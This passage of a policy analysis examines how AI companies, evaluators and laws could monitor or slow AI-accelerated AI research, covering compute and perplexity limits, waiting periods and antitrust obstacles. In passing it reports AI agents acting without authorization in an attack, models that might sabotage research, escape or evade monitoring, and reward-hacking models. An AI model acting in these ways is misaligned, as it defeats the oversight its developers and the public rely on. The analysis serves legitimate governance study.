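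There is still reason to monitor the models. One that sabotages research or escapes from the company would be dangerous however fast AI research moves, and undetected misbehavior could also affect later models.

Monitoring can also slow research indirectly, because a company may stop work when it finds a problem. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, in addition to the April freeze. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its frontier models after the September incident. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had cut off internal access to a model after the model misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access with more monitoring.

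The delays were probably small. Anthropic's one-month freeze stopped only one part of the work, and even stopping all research for that month would have taken up about 8% of the year. Some of these pauses may also have saved time later, since faulty training environments waste compute and produce worse models.

### What monitoring for purpose would need

A developer that wanted to limit its own capability research could use many of the same monitoring tools. OpenAI's monitor already compared agents' behavior with company rules, so it could in principle check a rule about research if the company wrote one. To make such a rule work, a company would need four things that its current monitoring doesn't provide.

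Someone has to label each project by whether it is meant to make models more capable, make them safer or do something else. Managers already know why they approved a project, and classifiers could do much of the labeling, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggested. But the labels would become less reliable once they had consequences. If capability projects faced a limit and safety projects did not, teams would have a reason to describe mixed work as safety research. Someone who doesn't benefit from how projects are labeled would have to check a sample of the labels.

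**Computing power recorded for each project.** Anthropic has shown that a company can record this at least roughly. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. The remaining 94% includes work other than capability research, so a company would have to divide it further before setting a limit.

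Recording compute matters because compute is the input a company can most easily ration. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 2.8 times as productive. To return to the old pace by cutting compute alone, the company could keep only a share X of its compute that satisfies, under Greenblatt's rule of thumb,

2.8^0.55 × X^0.45 = 1,

which gives X ≈ 0.28. It would have to cut the compute for capability research by more than 70%. The rule is too rough to trust for such a large change, but it suggests that a mild limit on compute would only partly offset the help researchers get from AI.

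**Human approval of research decisions.** People can't approve every decision that agents make. Suppose each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents produced one decision a week that needed approval, and each review took a person half an hour. The reviews would take 15,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 375 people. Approval is more realistic for a few decisions with large effects, such as starting a big training run, giving a research direction a lot of compute, or adding an agent-discovered method to the next flagship model.

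Anthropic says it is considering human review of some decisions and does not expect to let Claude build its successors unsupervised. This is not a binding commitment, and it does not specify how much supervision would be enough. Requiring supervision would also do little about the acceleration so far, because Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and the requirement would permit nearly all of that use. Human approval slows research only if people sometimes refuse or take long enough over each decision to limit how many go through.

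Both OpenAI and Anthropic have people outside the research team who could say no to it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group and board committee that oversee OpenAI's thresholds may also examine these decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

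These people consider whether a model is safe enough for its next use. None of the published rules requires them to refuse a project because it would speed up research too much. Giving them that task would be a small change to the rules, but they would then have to turn down safe, useful work that their own company wants.

Companies do measure the pace of their AI research. Anthropic tracks signs of acceleration and shared some of the results privately for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also rates how far AI has automated each part of its research, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, it rated AI as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work measured. These measurements would show whether a limit was working, but no limit currently depends on them.

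### Outside evaluators in the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models before release, which revealed little about how a company used them. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined each company's most capable internal models, how it used and monitored AI, and how its pace of progress was changing. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, independent of product releases. A regular schedule suits the problem much better, since a company can accelerate its research with a model it never releases. But the companies had to approve any private information METR published.

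In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than some of METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked the review's publication, though it didn't. For its November review of the same report's section on automated research, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing information mattered to METR's conclusions.

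Anthropic compares the embedded staff to bank examiners, but METR can only report what it finds, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Even so, METR has come closer than any other outside organization to monitoring acceleration.

OpenAI's program is narrower. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms.

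| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it (four months) | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
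| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that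 no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz considers all four organizations good choices and the work valuable. But he says the access is nothing like an employee's, and that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

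The four announced projects cover alignment and safeguards, and none is about the pace of OpenAI's research either. All four could therefore succeed without showing whether OpenAI is accelerating as Anthropic is. This omission is significant because OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement in the same month.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 is the clearest law on internal use. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters because outsiders seldom see how developers use their models internally.

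However, the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model does something such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. Faster research does not count by itself, so a company could double its pace of research, describe its safeguards accurately and comply fully.

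New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Neither law limits how much capability research a company may do with its own models, or requires outside approval for it.

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, according to a passage quoted in METR's comparison of safety policies. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that companies should consider when looking for sources of serious risk.

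The AI Act applies less clearly to internal use. Its duties cover models that a company places on the EU market. According to a recital, which guides how courts read the Act, these duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and that don't affect people's rights. A model used only for research might fall under this exception, though regulators could argue that research on the next product is essential to providing it.

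Legal action, like the companies' monitoring, has so far responded to misbehavior. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The dispute is about unauthorized actions by OpenAI's agents and does not cover how much authorized research they did.

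### Practical to check, costly to restrict

AI research is easiest to observe when developers use their own models. Every internal user has a known employer, which isn't true of every customer. Managers also have a record of what they approved, and most of the work runs on chips the company controls. METR needed only a small team and Anthropic's existing data to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

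This is difficult because a company would have to restrict the use of its models to speed up research, which helps it get ahead of rivals. By contrast, companies have good reasons of their own to catch a model that misbehaves, because it can damage their systems, reputation and legal position.

Companies sometimes put safety or security ahead of commercial pressure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular internal model in July "at expense to internal acceleration". Before the summer's disclosures, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to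 meet its safety standards. These are real sacrifices, but both companies made them because of security problems or misbehavior, and neither has announced a pause on the grounds that its research was going too fast.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a company is restraining itself. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details could help others speed up their AI research too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies fear evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals. In that review, OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not say whether OpenAI had redacted anything from it.

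Confidential inspection can protect research methods while still giving the public a result. METR published an acceleration factor for Anthropic, though much of the evidence behind it stayed secret. Readers then have to trust the inspector, which would be easier if the company didn't choose the inspector or set the terms. Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, which is the kind of evidence most needed for monitoring what a developer uses its models for.

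AI companies could publish some figures without revealing much about their methods. Anthropic proposes that they regularly publish how much of their research is automated, how much of it they monitor, how quickly they review alarms and how often cases reach a person, and that outside evaluators check the numbers. Only the first of these figures would help much in measuring acceleration. Companies could also publish the share of compute that goes to capability research and an estimate of their acceleration factor, which Anthropic already calculates.

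## Rival developers, open-weight models and limits that bind everyone

The last premise of the case for prevention is that rules can apply to the people and companies that matter. A contract or a request filter restricts only one developer's customers, and a frontier safety framework restricts only the developer that wrote it. How much these measures slow AI research depends on what the restricted customers and developers can use instead, and on what everyone else does.

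### What a refused customer can use instead

A refused customer loses at most the advantage of the blocked model over the best substitute, which may be a rival's model, an older model or an open-weight model. Let U be the researcher uplift from the blocked model and S the uplift from the best substitute. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with compute unchanged, the customer's research runs at

(S / U)^0.55

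times the pace it would otherwise have had. If the blocked model makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and the substitute makes them 2.3 times as productive, research slows by about 10%. With no AI at all, it would slow by 43%.

Substitutes for the best model tend to arrive quickly. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that other models would match it within months, and open models slightly later, according to the WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had said in April that people should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. Both were talking about cybersecurity, but finding and exploiting software flaws also relies largely on coding.

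Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the method. Epoch AI at one point put the average lag at 3 months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two groups on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. In the same comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

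The lag may be shorter in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for accelerating AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, are closest to American ones in this skill. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer still sees which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

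The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch estimates the overall trend at 16.6 points a year, so a model eight months behind is about 11 points behind. If the leaders improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the difference would be about 22 points. A restriction would then put the refused customer at a greater disadvantage, even though the substitutes were no older.

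### When the weights are public or stolen

Filters and contracts work because customers send their requests to the developer's computers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the filters, and the developer has no account to suspend. A license may still forbid some uses, but the developer can't see the requests that would reveal a violation.

Limits built into a model during training remain when its weights are published, though anyone who has the weights can restore some of the missing capabilities with further training. A thief might not need to, because the most valuable weights to steal are those of internal models, which may never have had such limits.

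Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what they rent abroad. A thief with a copy of Anthropic's best model could not run tens of thousands of agents at once without a very large data center. Stolen weights would therefore speed up a well-equipped rival much more than a small group.

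### Who gains when only outsiders are restricted

The opposite worry is that restrictions will hold back outsiders but not the leading developers. Suppose a leader advances at twice the old pace, and a rival without access to the leader's model advances at 1.7 times the old pace. The leader then pulls further ahead each year by 3.6 months of progress at the old pace. If better models also speed up research more, the lead widens by more each year.

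Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, called Anthropic's original hidden filter a tactic to entrench its position. Lambert also argued that the filter would backfire by giving builders of open models a shared reason to make AI that they could trust and modify. If they succeed, some of the people Anthropic meant to slow will have models with no filter. Lambert's evidence is the reactions of colleagues, which are a poor guide to how many developers switched.

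Competition also makes outside checking harder. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals. The more a company's methods would help its rivals, the less it can show the public about how fast it is progressing, so a company with a long lead has the most to withhold.

The usual reply is that wider access would speed everyone up. In the example, opening the leader's model to the rival would close the gap by raising the rival's pace to 2, without slowing the leader. Companies with weaker safeguards would also speed up. Someone who mainly fears one company or state gaining unchecked power has reason to accept this, but someone who mainly fears that research will outpace safety work does not.

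Another argument for letting a careful developer keep its lead is that it can use that lead to slow down, though this only works if it does so. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two steps towards slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making later models more capable for 14 days after training it. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt.

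The 14-day rule restricts Anthropic's own capability research more directly than anything in its safety framework. Its effect is probably small, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose Anthropic trains a new frontier model every 90 days, and the new model raises uplift from 2.5 to 2.8. Going without it makes research about 6% slower during the wait, or about 1% slower over the whole cycle. The rule would matter more if the new model could do something the old one couldn't, such as build a successor with little help.

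Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. That makes it likely that a delay happened, but it also makes the delay less of a new sacrifice. Evaluators with employee-like access could check both the date and the rule for what counts as safety work.

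### Would foreign rivals overtake a slower leader?

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. ChinaTalk has tried to estimate that lead. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies use models internally before releasing them.

If American developers halved their pace for a year and Chinese developers kept theirs, the American lead would shrink from nine months to three. ChinaTalk expects the lead to shrink less, because Chinese companies rely on American progress and would have less to copy if it slowed. They distill American models, buy training tasks that have become cheap, and copy methods that others have already tested. Without this help, they might be 13 or 14 months behind.

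This estimate is based on scarce data, and half of it comes from a single calculation about compute and distillation. It also doesn't show how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that they treat any Chinese advantage, such as one in resources, as a reason to get further ahead first. If so, a restriction that depends on having a comfortable lead may never take effect.

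### Limits on computing power

A rule that covered every developer would avoid much of this trouble, since no one could gain by ignoring it. The nearest thing in the United States so far is a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but none of these measures limits the pace of research.

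The simplest binding limit would cap the number of operations in a training run. Better methods weaken such a cap over time, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recognizes in its draft treaty, and recent figures suggest that this is already happening. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's law uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. A cap at that level would not have restricted most of Anthropic's releases in a year when the company's progress roughly doubled in speed.

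Another option is to limit the compute that a company spends on capability research, including experiments. This more directly limits the activity people worry about, but it requires a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development, and they exclude anything that uses little compute.

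The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety and for serving outside users. But every exemption again gives companies an incentive to relabel their work. A small experiment that reveals a better training method could also contribute more than a large run that confirms an old one.

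### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November, OpenAI proposed measuring the model itself. Jakub Pachocki set out the idea on November 22, and Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on it on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, which for the first limit would be the ability to monitor models.

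Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the model assigns some probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is

ℓ = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e^ℓ. A log-perplexity of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

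Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what models can do comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly make use of this ability. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts, works as a measure whether people or AI did the research. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a better basis for a limit than compute because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

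Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. IT之家 lists the OpenAI models Kaplan compared and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
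|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the far more capable o3. Across three Claude Sonnet models, scores also rose from 130 to 140 points with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A model trained in faulty reward environments can learn to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend, so a limit on pretraining might produce less capable models that are harder to trust.

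Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would still slow progress, by fitting a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the pace of progress (95% interval, 35% to 75% of the old pace). Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for closed models. Developers facing a cap would also put more effort into whatever it didn't cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

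Log-perplexity is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

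Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite however capable it is. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. A developer could also pretrain a little less and make up the difference later.

OpenAI anticipated several of these problems. Pachocki's list of weaknesses includes that companies are hard to compare and that later training is ignored, according to Mint's *Explained*, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan also wants a combination, including capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI accelerates research. The two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggested, but they still lack a numerical limit and someone to enforce it.

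Slowing AI research would take a different rule from a limit on model capability. Even under a well-measured limit, a developer could keep using its best permitted model for research, collect better training methods, and apply them all at once when the limit rose.

### Waiting periods and bills in Congress

Amodei's proposed law includes a waiting period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. An inspector would need to know when training ended and which models the company's researchers used afterwards, both of which leave records. Companies could evade the rule by calling capability research safety work, or by presenting a new model as a minor update of an old one. In the example above, with a new model every 90 days, this wait would slow research by 4%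 to 6%.

Three bills in Congress would go further in other ways. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would do little to stop the model from accelerating AI research and development if the company could keep using it internally while waiting for approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

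The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, bears most directly on acceleration, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The regulator would have to measure that growth well enough to defend its decision in court. METR's results for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. If the legal limit were 1.5 times, Anthropic's lawyers could point to the analyses that put the company below it. A company could also hold back its best results from the tests.

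Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At twice the old pace, that is three years' worth of normal progress.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms for executives who violate it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to something illegal. The bill would also suspend advanced development until safety requirements exist, and that suspension would need a much less precise threshold.

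### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A few companies could agree on limits faster than a legislature could pass a law, but US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Delaying better products can harm customers just as raising prices can. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competition itself threatened public safety.

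On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone, because *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may get to read the companies' messages to one another.

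Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem, because each developer could adopt the limits without making an agreement with the others. But a developer that slowed down alone would want some assurance that the others will follow, and seeking that assurance creates the legal risk. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would remove most of that risk.

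### Can the US government restrict AI research itself?

A law would also face constitutional questions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably accept a requirement that AI models get government approval. Classifying dangerous AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

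Forbidding researchers to publish their findings is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That is difficult when the harm comes from many small advances over several years.

It is less certain whether the First Amendment protects code. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a researcher challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. The trial court agreed that the program was protected speech, but the litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, probably does not protect model weights, and does not cover hardware. They also expect it to protect what people create with language models. A cap on compute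 therefore seems more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on using a model to write training code.

An agency would also need clear authority from Congress, since courts are reluctant to find such broad powers in old statutes. Mark and Scher warn that even with that authority, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

Nuclear research is the best precedent for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government classify it, but physicists began keeping results secret before any law required them to. In 1940 they withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy helped because the German experiment failed. But an AI developer with enough chips can repeat an experiment many times, and coding models reduce the work each attempt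 takes.
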